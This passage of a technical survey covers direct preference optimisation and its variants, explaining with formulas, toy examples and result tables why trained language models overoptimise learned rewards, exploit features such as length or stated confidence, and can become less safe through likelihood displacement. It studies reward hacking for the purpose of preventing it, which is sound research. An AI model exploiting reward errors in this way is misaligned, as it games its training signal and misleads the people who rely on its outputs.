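loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + u(x, y_w) − u(x, y_l))

where r̂ is now DPO's implicit reward. The only change to DPO is a margin equal to the difference in uncertainty. If the preferred response has an uncertainty of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.2, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from DPO's usual 0.5 to 0.21, so the policy moves less towards a response whose value is in doubt. With the uncertainties the other way round, the weight rises to 0.79 and the policy moves away from the uncertain response faster.

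When both responses are equally uncertain, the margin is zero and the pair counts as much as one with no uncertainty. Houliston and colleagues therefore prefer a version that multiplies each implicit reward by exp(u/τ), where τ is a constant, so that a small change in the policy's probabilities is enough to fit a preference between uncertain responses. This version is less exact, because log Z(x) has a different multiplier for each response, so it no longer cancels, and the loss omits what remains. Houliston and colleagues report better results than with ordinary DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's conversations, including on prompts where the responses were especially uncertain.

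Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add a term to the reward model's loss that favours rewards under which even the best policy would achieve little. This avoids estimating uncertainty, because standard confidence intervals become intractable for large networks. In the rare-flaw example with β at 1, the best policy appears to achieve 3.2 after the KL penalty if the flawed responses score 10, but only 0.5 if they get their true reward of −3. The extra term therefore favours the lower score when the comparisons provide no information about these responses, though many comparisons supporting the high score can outweigh it.

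This achievable value depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which comparisons do not determine. Cen and colleagues fix it by requiring that the responses of a chosen calibration policy, π_cal, have an average reward of zero. The reward then drops out of the formula, as it does in DPO, and the full loss is

DPO loss − αβ E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where the average is over responses from π_cal, and α sets the degree of pessimism. Training therefore keeps the calibration policy's responses likely, which leaves less probability for everything else. This is the clearest example of pessimism without a separate reward model or an explicit measure of uncertainty. But developers have to choose π_cal, and the extra term does not distinguish between those of its responses that people have compared hundreds of times and those they have never compared.

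In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) calculate uncertainty from the preference comparisons. They give each response an uncertainty radius κ and maximise the lowest reward within that distance of the estimate. The result is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and then rescaled, so developers can apply this adjustment without retraining. With β at 0.1 and κ at 0.3, the factor is 0.05.

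The radius depends on how well comparisons connect a response to the others. Ahmed and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network, in which each comparison is a wire and resistance represents uncertainty. If people compared A with B 100 times and B with C once, the resistance is 0.01 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 1.01 between A and C. In a grid world with uneven data, this method had an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often.

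The calculation works only when the same responses appear repeatedly, as actions do in a grid world. In language data, most responses appear in only one comparison, and the responses that a policy will write later appear in none. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, Ahmed and colleagues therefore replaced the comparison counts with a score based on how strongly the DPO policy favoured one response over the other. The adjusted policy preferred the right response in 58% of pairs, the same rate as before the adjustment, with a confidence interval that includes 50%.

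Estimating uncertainty for new text requires a model that generalises from the responses people have compared, and its uncertainty estimates can be wrong. Houliston and colleagues assume that developers can get these estimates from a reward model or from the data collection, and they used an ensemble in their experiments. Developers who add pessimism to DPO this way lose much of its simplicity, because they again have to train models to judge responses before training the policy.

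## Why direct optimisation can still overoptimise

Without added pessimism, DPO relies on the reference policy and β to keep the policy away from bad responses that nobody has compared. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that this doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Quality rose and then fell as training moved the policy away from the reference, much as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiment with learned scores.

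### The same rise and fall

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using three direct losses and seven values of β. As the margin between the two implicit rewards widens, DPO's loss keeps falling, SLiC-HF's stops falling at a fixed margin, and the loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) falls until the margin reaches a target, then rises. The team then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

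With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β, which lets the policy move far from the reference, usually reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the data. From then on, win rates fell while the KL divergence kept growing. Repeated passes over the same pairs can't explain this decline, because it began before training had reached most of the pairs.

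The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model overoptimised less, and with IPO little or not at all. Quality also rose and then fell with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's conversations. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the summarisation win rates well, but so does a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve. The data therefore show that quality rises and falls, but not the exact form of the curve.

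Developers cannot reliably find the peak in win rate from the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC-HF, this accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no better as a guide. As with a separate reward model, developers need to collect new judgements of the responses the policy now writes.

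### Many policies fit the same comparisons

DPO's loss depends only on differences between the log-ratios of responses in the data. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third. If z is the difference between the implicit rewards of the first two, the total loss is

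−log σ(z) − log σ(−z)

which is lowest at z = 0. If the reference policy gives the first two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so fits the labels perfectly. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore fit equally well, although the second policy always gives the response that nobody judged. (The logarithm of zero is undefined, so strictly speaking the second policy is a limit, but 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.999 would do just as well.)

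The contradictory labels simplify the example by giving the loss a finite minimum, but the same freedom exists with any labels. Halving the probabilities of both responses in a pair leaves the loss on that pair unchanged and moves the freed probability to other responses.

A reward model fitted to these two labels would score the first two responses equally, but the labels would not constrain its score for the third either. However, the KL penalty in the second stage covers every response the policy might produce. If the reward model happened to score all three equally, the best policy would be the reference policy. DPO's loss, by contrast, does not favour the reference policy over (0, 0, 1).

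The example shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. A policy that started at the reference and processed both labels together would not move, because the two gradients cancel. The researchers therefore ran a small experiment to see what training does. A policy makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

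All three losses moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the preference data, usually to just a few of them. The preferred sequence often lost much of its probability too. Results with DPO varied widely between repeated runs, and sometimes the preferred sequence kept a large share, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. A single preference is a deliberately extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

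The team also suggests a reason why a small β might make matters worse. In a language model, the value of choosing a token depends on everything that could follow it, including continuations that nobody has compared. A policy trained with DPO implicitly combines the values of these continuations as

β log Σ π_ref exp(value/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives a familiar continuation 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10%. The familiar one has a value of 0, and the network wrongly assigns the unfamiliar one a value of 3. With β at 10, the formula gives 0.34, close to the average of 0.3. With β at 0.1, it gives 2.8, close to the maximum of 3. One overestimate can therefore raise the value of all the tokens that lead to it, even if training never samples the continuation. This would explain why runs with a small β declined early, but the team did not test this separately.

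### Unanimous labels and unlimited margins

The Bradley–Terry model creates another problem for pairs whose labels all agree, including any pair with a single label. If 99 people out of 100 prefer response A, the best-fitting reward gap is 4.6. If all 100 do, a larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite best-fitting gap.

Azar and others raised this objection to DPO in the paper that introduced IPO. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) turned it into a proof in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, for any β above zero, the DPO loss reaches its minimum only in the limit where every rejected response has a probability of zero. Predicting the annotator's choice with 99.99% confidence requires the two responses'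 log-ratios to differ by 92 when β is 0.1 and by 18 when β is 0.5. Training to the minimum would push both gaps to infinity, and a larger β would only slow their growth.

The proof also shows that the policies that reach this minimum are exactly those that give every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero. A policy could therefore reach it while giving all the preferred responses together a probability of one in a million and assigning the rest to text that appears nowhere in the data.

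Real training stops long before it reaches such a limit, and β matters until then. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β. The assumption that the policy can set each probability separately is also unrealistic, although Fisch and colleagues point out that policies with billions of parameters, trained on only one or a few labels per pair, come closer to satisfying it than one might think.

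Unanimous labels also push a separate reward model towards infinite score gaps, but developers can limit its scores before training a policy on them. With finite scores, the KL-penalised policy never assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model could produce. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so developers have no separate stage in which to limit the scores.

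### How a preferred response loses probability

Training on a preference can make the preferred response itself less likely, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. In its experiments, training a language model to refuse unsafe requests sometimes made the model less safe. The paper attributes this to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses.

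A toy model with one adjustable weight, θ, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network places three responses on a scale from compliance to refusal, with "Sure, here is how" at −1, a mild refusal at 1 and a firm refusal at 2. A response's probability is proportional to exp(θ × position), and θ starts at 0, so each response has a probability of 33%. An annotator prefers the mild refusal to the firm one, and training can widen the margin between them only by lowering θ. With β at 1, lowering θ to −1 raises the predicted preference for the mild refusal from 50% to 73%. It also raises the probability of compliance to 84%, while the mild refusal falls to 11% and the firm refusal to 4%.

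A real network has many more weights, so it can usually separate two responses in other ways. When the responses' internal representations are very similar, it has fewer ways to separate them without affecting everything else. The researchers derived a measure of this similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. In their experiments, removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores kept the model from becoming less safe, with no change to the DPO loss function.

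A falling probability is not always a bad sign. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses. In that case, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is roughly

−KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's can't be positive. It is zero when the two models match, so it falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In one set of experiments, win rates first rose while the preferred responses lost probability, then declined. Whether this drop in probability does harm depends on which other responses become more likely, and the training loss doesn't measure that.

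### Setting a finite target

IPO deals with unlimited margins by giving each pair a target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives its loss as

(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/2)²

With β at 0.1, IPO's loss is zero when the log-ratios differ by 5, and it grows if they move further apart. At the same difference, DPO with the same β would give the annotator's choice a probability of only 62% and keep increasing the difference. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty, and that probability can't exceed 1 however many people agree.

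According to the survey, Azar and others showed in a small synthetic problem that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. The 2024 summarisation experiments partly support this, since IPO kept the policy closer to the reference and overoptimised less. But IPO also produced a hump, and in the experiment with 27 sequences it moved probability outside the data, as the other losses did. IPO's target fixes only the difference between two log-ratios, so values of 5 and 0 fit as well as −5 and −10.

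Fisch and colleagues propose a target that varies from pair to pair. They first train an ordinary reward model and then train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the model's scores:

(r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁) + r̂(x, y₂))²

Reward model distillation trains the policy so that the difference between two responses' log-ratios equals the difference between their reward model scores divided by β. If the scores differ by 2 and β is 0.1, the log-ratios should differ by 20. Developers can score all the responses once before training, so the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. The pairs don't need human labels, so developers can include responses that nobody has compared. With a sufficiently diverse set of responses, the method has the same solution as RLHF with that reward model.

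This equivalence also means the policy inherits the reward model's errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a pessimistic version, which trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. In their tests, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially in the pessimistic version. This result supports keeping a learned score, because the improvement comes from restoring the reward model that DPO removed.

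### Penalising reliance on thin evidence

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimisation is unavoidable when the data cover few responses, or whether existing methods make poor use of the data. They argue that the methods are partly to blame, because KL divergence is a poor measure of how well the data support a policy. A better one is the coverage coefficient,

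C = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Consider two policies, each with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference. One spreads its probability evenly over the best 37% of the reference's responses and has a coverage coefficient of 2.7. The other raises a one-in-1,000 response to 22% of its output and has a coefficient of about 49. If annotators judged 10,000 responses sampled from the reference, about 3,700 of them would tell us something about the first policy, but only about 10 would show the response that the second one favours.

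χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the coverage coefficient. This changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) in the loss with the log-ratio plus the ratio itself. If a response becomes 100 times as likely and β is 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.46 in DPO and 10.5 in χPO. A small rise in probability is therefore enough to fit a strong preference in χPO. If a response becomes much less likely, the ratio is close to zero, so the change makes little difference.

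In the rare-flaw example, with flawed responses scored at 10 and β at 1, the combined penalty cuts their share of the output from 93% to about 0.9%. It raises the expected true reward from −2.7 to 0.44, which is higher than the KL penalty alone achieves at any β.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO and PPO, it can depend on the worst-covered candidate policy. They also criticise adding an imitation term to DPO, an approach that Cen and colleagues derived differently. Its existing guarantees rely on convexity, a mathematical condition that large language models don't satisfy, and the method can fail without it. χPO's own guarantee still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that, without that assumption, no method can have a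 guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover one policy.

### Ignoring pairs that the policy has left behind

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to a mismatch between the training pairs and the policy. Let ρ be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Near the start of training, DPO's loss for a pair is approximately

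log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term widens the margin and the last term limits how far it widens. If the pairs came from the current policy, the last term would act like a KL penalty. In offline training the pairs come from the reference policy, so the last term acts less like a KL penalty as the current policy moves away from the reference. It can then even lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to responses outside the data.

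Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's loss by

w = (π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) × (π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

and cap the weight so that a few pairs can't dominate. A pair with log-ratios of 5 and −5 has a weight of 1. If the log-ratios are −5 and −15, the weight is about two in a billion, so the pair no longer affects training. The average ratio fell during their experiments, which means that training gradually came to a halt. They compare this effect to early stopping, but without the need for an evaluation set to find the stopping point.

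Nguyen and colleagues compared five methods by training Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and score the results. With β at 0.01, DPO, DPO with an imitation term, and DPO with a length penalty all overoptimised: their results peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined. χPO and importance sampling avoided the decline. The researchers also compared the five methods on general instructions and conversations, with β at 0.05.

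| | Conversations, GPT-4 as judge | Conversations, reward model as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 81.8% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation term | 66.5% | 81.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 58.0% | 83.9% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0% | 84.6% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The first three columns are win rates, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10. Importance sampling scored highest on three of the four measures, and χPO scored highest on AlpacaEval. However, the imitation term and χPO both did worse than plain DPO on conversations, so preventing a decline at a very small β doesn't guarantee a better policy at an ordinary one. All five methods used the same β, but a given β restrains χPO's policy more strongly than DPO's, so tuning each method separately might change the order. The rankings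 also differed sharply between judges. On conversations, DPO with a length penalty came second under the reward model but last under GPT-4, 13 points behind plain DPO.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Length is the best-known feature that policies exploit, and developers can penalise it directly. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policy still overoptimised, possibly more than before. One reason may be that a policy can exploit other features instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this effect and demonstrates it in a model trained with a reward model.

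In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

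The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but shorter answers may also have become less accurate for other reasons, such as the model having less room to work out the facts. The experiment shows that the penalty increased both confidence and errors, but not that the confidence caused the errors.

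Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of test responses can't show whether such a correction worked. They construct four cases that have identical rewards and test data and differ only in the reference policy. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the problem to another feature in a third, and overcorrects in the last. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure true quality and several features of the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on reducing such biases, and none reports enough evidence to show that a correction succeeded without side effects.

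The theory extends to DPO and similar methods, because their implicit rewards can also depend on several correlated features. But the training experiment used a separate reward model, so there is no direct evidence yet of how strong the effect is in DPO.

### How much improvement the comparisons allow

Better losses can't extract information that the comparisons don't contain. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the improvement that any method can achieve with a given number of comparisons. The limit applies equally to a learned score, to DPO and to any other use of the data. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and σ the standard deviation of true reward, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

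σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The part that depends on K limits how much a policy can improve at a given distance from the reference, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Picking the best of 1,000 responses with a perfect score moves the policy 5.9 nats from the reference and gains 3.2 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 3.4. The other part follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. In the theory, each response's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so the comparisons give no information about any other response. A policy can then do no better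 than pick the best of those 2pM, and the average maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n.

Each additional comparison therefore helps less than the last. With p at 1 and no limit on K, the maximum gain is 4.7 standard deviations for 30,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises it by about 10%. If only one response in 100 suits a given prompt, the increase is about 17%. The formula also suggests a KL budget. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1, the two quantities are equal at about 13 nats. A larger budget can't raise the maximum gain, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

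Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even if the labels contain the random disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Huang and colleagues could still be right that existing methods waste data, because the limit applies to the best possible method, and DPO and PPO may not reach it.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they searched through up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any search size. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3%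 for √M and 57.1% for M. With larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M, though the difference was still small.

The experiment confirms that returns diminish steeply, but it is weaker evidence for the theory behind the formula. All the test prompts were new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising from the responses they had seen. In the theory, a comparison is useful for a new prompt only if one of the compared responses also suits that prompt. Real rewards depend on shared features such as accuracy and clarity, and a network that learned these features from a few thousand comparisons could judge millions of new responses. The limit based on M would then no longer hold, but the limit based on K still would if rewards were normally distributed. The researchers also reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, so they did not test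 whether PPO or DPO follows the same curve.

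## Whether a separate reward model gives a better policy

Aouad and colleagues' limit gives neither DPO nor the two-stage method an advantage. Both start from the same assumptions and objective, so if one gives a better policy, it must make better use of the same data.

In theory, training a separate reward model and then optimising a policy against it can give the same result as DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same solutions if training is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. A policy trained with DPO is the best policy for its own implicit reward. If no other reward fits the comparisons better, the two-stage method could learn the same reward and would then arrive at the same policy.

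*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every policy the two-stage method can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has further minima. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason the methods are not equivalent. However, the proof's example of a further minimum depends on a response that the reference policy never gives, whereas a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. When the reference policy is a language model, a reward model that overrates the response can also lead the two-stage method to the bad policy in the example.

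In practice the two methods can still produce different policies, because training may find different solutions and networks have limited capacity. A score may be simpler than a policy and take fewer comparisons to learn. A reward model can also score responses that the policy generates during training, whereas offline DPO uses only the recorded pairs. The reward model and the policy may also depart from people's preferences in different ways.

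### A claim that the equivalence is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the theoretical tie often fails. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, let δ(π) be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy gives the preferred response more often. The best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

δ(π\*) = δ(π_ref) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

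If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, δ(π\*) can be negative, and even the best policy gives the rejected response more often than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if this happens for no pair in the data.

A small example contradicts the "only if". Suppose the reference policy gives response A 10% of the time and response B 90%, the reward of A is higher by 1, and β is 1. The best policy gives A only 23% of the time, so the condition fails. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, 73% of the labels favour A, and the DPO loss is

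−0.73 log σ(z) − 0.27 log σ(−z)

where z is the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The loss is lowest at z = 1, and the policy with that margin also gives A 23% of the time. With unlimited labels and an unrestricted policy, DPO therefore reaches the two-stage optimum whether or not the condition holds.

The proof is wrong because it omits the 27% of labels that favour B. To show that the two-stage optimum does not minimise the DPO loss, Yang and colleagues make the preferred response slightly more likely and find that the loss falls, but they count only the labels that favour this response. With those labels alone, the loss would also fall if the condition held. In an appendix, they concede that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the best policy favours.

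The claim is still partly right when data are finite. With one label per pair, DPO keeps widening the margin and pushes the policy past the optimum for the true reward. But this happens whether or not a pair meets the condition, and a separate reward model fitted to the same labels has the same tendency. The two methods therefore differ less clearly on this problem than the theorem suggests.

A poor reference policy can also slow DPO down. Yang and colleagues measured δ(π_ref), the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the reference policy, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability starts 47 nats below the rejected one's and β is 0.1. By the time the two responses are equally likely, their implicit rewards differ by 4.7, and the pair's weight in training has fallen from 0.5 to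 0.009. A policy can therefore have a low loss on a pair while still giving the rejected response a higher probability.

In the same measurements, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The correction from the reward averaged only 0.2, so this figure mostly counts pairs in which the reference policy assigned a lower probability to the preferred response. That is less alarming than it sounds, because every extra token lowers a response's probability, and a long response is therefore usually less likely than a short one, however good it is.

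Yang and colleagues also deliberately created bad reference policies by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. Policies trained from these references with DPO had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge. Policies trained with their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, had win rates of 24% to 28%. The margin seems useful, but they did not train a two-stage policy from the same references, so the experiment can't show whether using a reward model would have worked better.

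### When a model is too simple

Training a separate reward model and optimising directly give substantially different results when the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method gives the better policy in each case, assuming unlimited data.

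Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 0, 0 and 3, the reference policy gives each equally often, and β is 1. The best policy gives the third response 91% of the time, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 2.00. Now suppose that a restricted reward model can represent only rewards that rise in equal steps (0, θ and 2θ), and that a restricted policy can have only implicit rewards of this form.

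| Expected reward minus KL penalty | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Restricted policy | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Restricted reward model | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Both restricted | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Equal steps cannot reproduce both the tie between the first two responses and the large lead of the third. The closest fit to people's comparisons is θ = 1.18, and a policy based on it gives the third response only 71% of the time. If the policy is restricted to equal steps, DPO produces this fit. The two-stage method first learns the exact rewards and then finds the best available policy, with θ of about 2.66, which gives the third response 93% of the time. Misfitting the tie does little harm because this policy rarely gives either of the tied responses. If the reward model is restricted instead, the two-stage method is limited to the θ = 1.18 fit and DPO is not.

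Shi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With unlimited data, the two-stage method is never worse than DPO if only the policy is too simple, and DPO is never worse if only the reward model is. If both are too simple in the same way, the methods perform equally well. If both are too simple but one can represent more than the other, either method can do better.

Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the bottom row of the table, this would raise DPO from 1.80 to about 1.96, because the policy soon stops giving the first response and comparisons with it lose their influence. In other cases they construct, a restricted policy gains nothing from new comparisons. Their theory assumes that the new labels follow people's true preferences. In most experiments a reward model supplies these labels, so "online DPO"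 often still uses a learned score.

To test the theory, the researchers trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to give safe answers, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak and when both were. The results fit the theory, but the researchers chose how much to weaken each model, so the experiment can't show which case is typical.

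Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually more limited than the reward model, because a reward model has to judge a finished response, while a policy has to weigh each token by the value of everything that could follow. They note that the InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. They are less convincing when they attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 film-review experiment to a weak reward model, since DPO also won when PPO used the true reward.

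With limited data, the number of features that each model has to learn matters too. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities depend in a similar way on d_P features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy after n comparisons is

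two-stage: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

plus a term for the KL penalty, which both methods share and which grows with β. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 features each and β at 0.1, both expressions equal 0.1. If the policy needs 1,000 features, DPO's rises to 1. A β of 0.32 would bring it down to 0.32, at the price of a larger penalty term.

The advantage shifts to DPO if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. The two-stage method then has an additional error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink its additional error by lowering β as the amount of data grows. Nika and colleagues and Shi and colleagues agree that a poor reward model favours DPO, although they measure performance differently. Another overview, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also concludes that the better method depends on the models' expressiveness, the available data and how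 the models are wrong.

### Whether a score is easier to learn

Learning a score might take less data than learning a policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. If people prefer a few paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall to all others, a learner can work out from those paths what counts as success. To learn a policy directly, it would need comparisons that reveal the right direction at every point in the maze.

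Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for responses of two tokens, where the reward of the first token depends on only k of its d features. The best policy for the first token depends on what could follow it, so the policy's implicit reward can depend on all d features even though the true reward depends on only a few. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can fall to the order of k log d / n, but DPO's cannot fall below the order of d / n.

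The difference may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained network's features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constant factors, this would make the reward model's error 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's. To get this benefit, developers would also have to search for the best small set of features, which is impractical with thousands of them. A practical alternative has a proven error bound of √(k log d / n). The proof of DPO's limit applies only to datasets with on the order of d² comparisons or more, and for datasets that large, this bound is no better than d / n.

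Experiments give better support for using a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies from the same GPT-2-large checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the data became scarcer, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward at predicting which answer was labelled better and which was labelled safer.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries. To separate two possible causes, they compared an ordinary reward model with two other scores. One used only a policy's token log-probabilities, and the other, DPO's implicit reward, also subtracted the reference policy's log-probabilities. The ordinary reward model did best on held-out comparisons, the score using only token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when they used each score to pick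 the best of many new summaries.

Part of DPO's disadvantage therefore appears on responses much like the training data. This complicates the earlier explanation that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an ordinary reward model to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues credit that finding to Lin and others (2024), but the weakness may simply follow from a poorer fit to familiar responses. Shi and colleagues also cite work by Razin and others in which DPO learned rewards less well than a separate reward model did, with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

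Even so, a score that ranks responses better may train a worse policy, as it often did in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues.

### Head-to-head results

The most recent studies favour training on new responses, but they do not show that a separate reward model always gives a better policy. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that works in rounds, consistently beat offline DPO. A preference model fitted to the original preference data labelled the new responses, so the gain could come from the new responses, the preference model or both.

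*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with an objective it calls "direct reward", using Anthropic's conversations. The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma models from two starting points, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared each trained model with the original instruction-tuned model 800 times and excluded ties.

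| Win rate against the original model | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from the instruction-tuned model | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, from the SFT model | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, from the instruction-tuned model | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, from the SFT model | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Direct reward had the higher win rate in three of the four settings, but DPO had the highest single win rate. For Qwen, changing the starting point raised DPO from no clear improvement to a win rate of 82%, so a comparison from only one starting point could favour either method. The figures are not a head-to-head ranking, because the trained models were never compared directly with each other.

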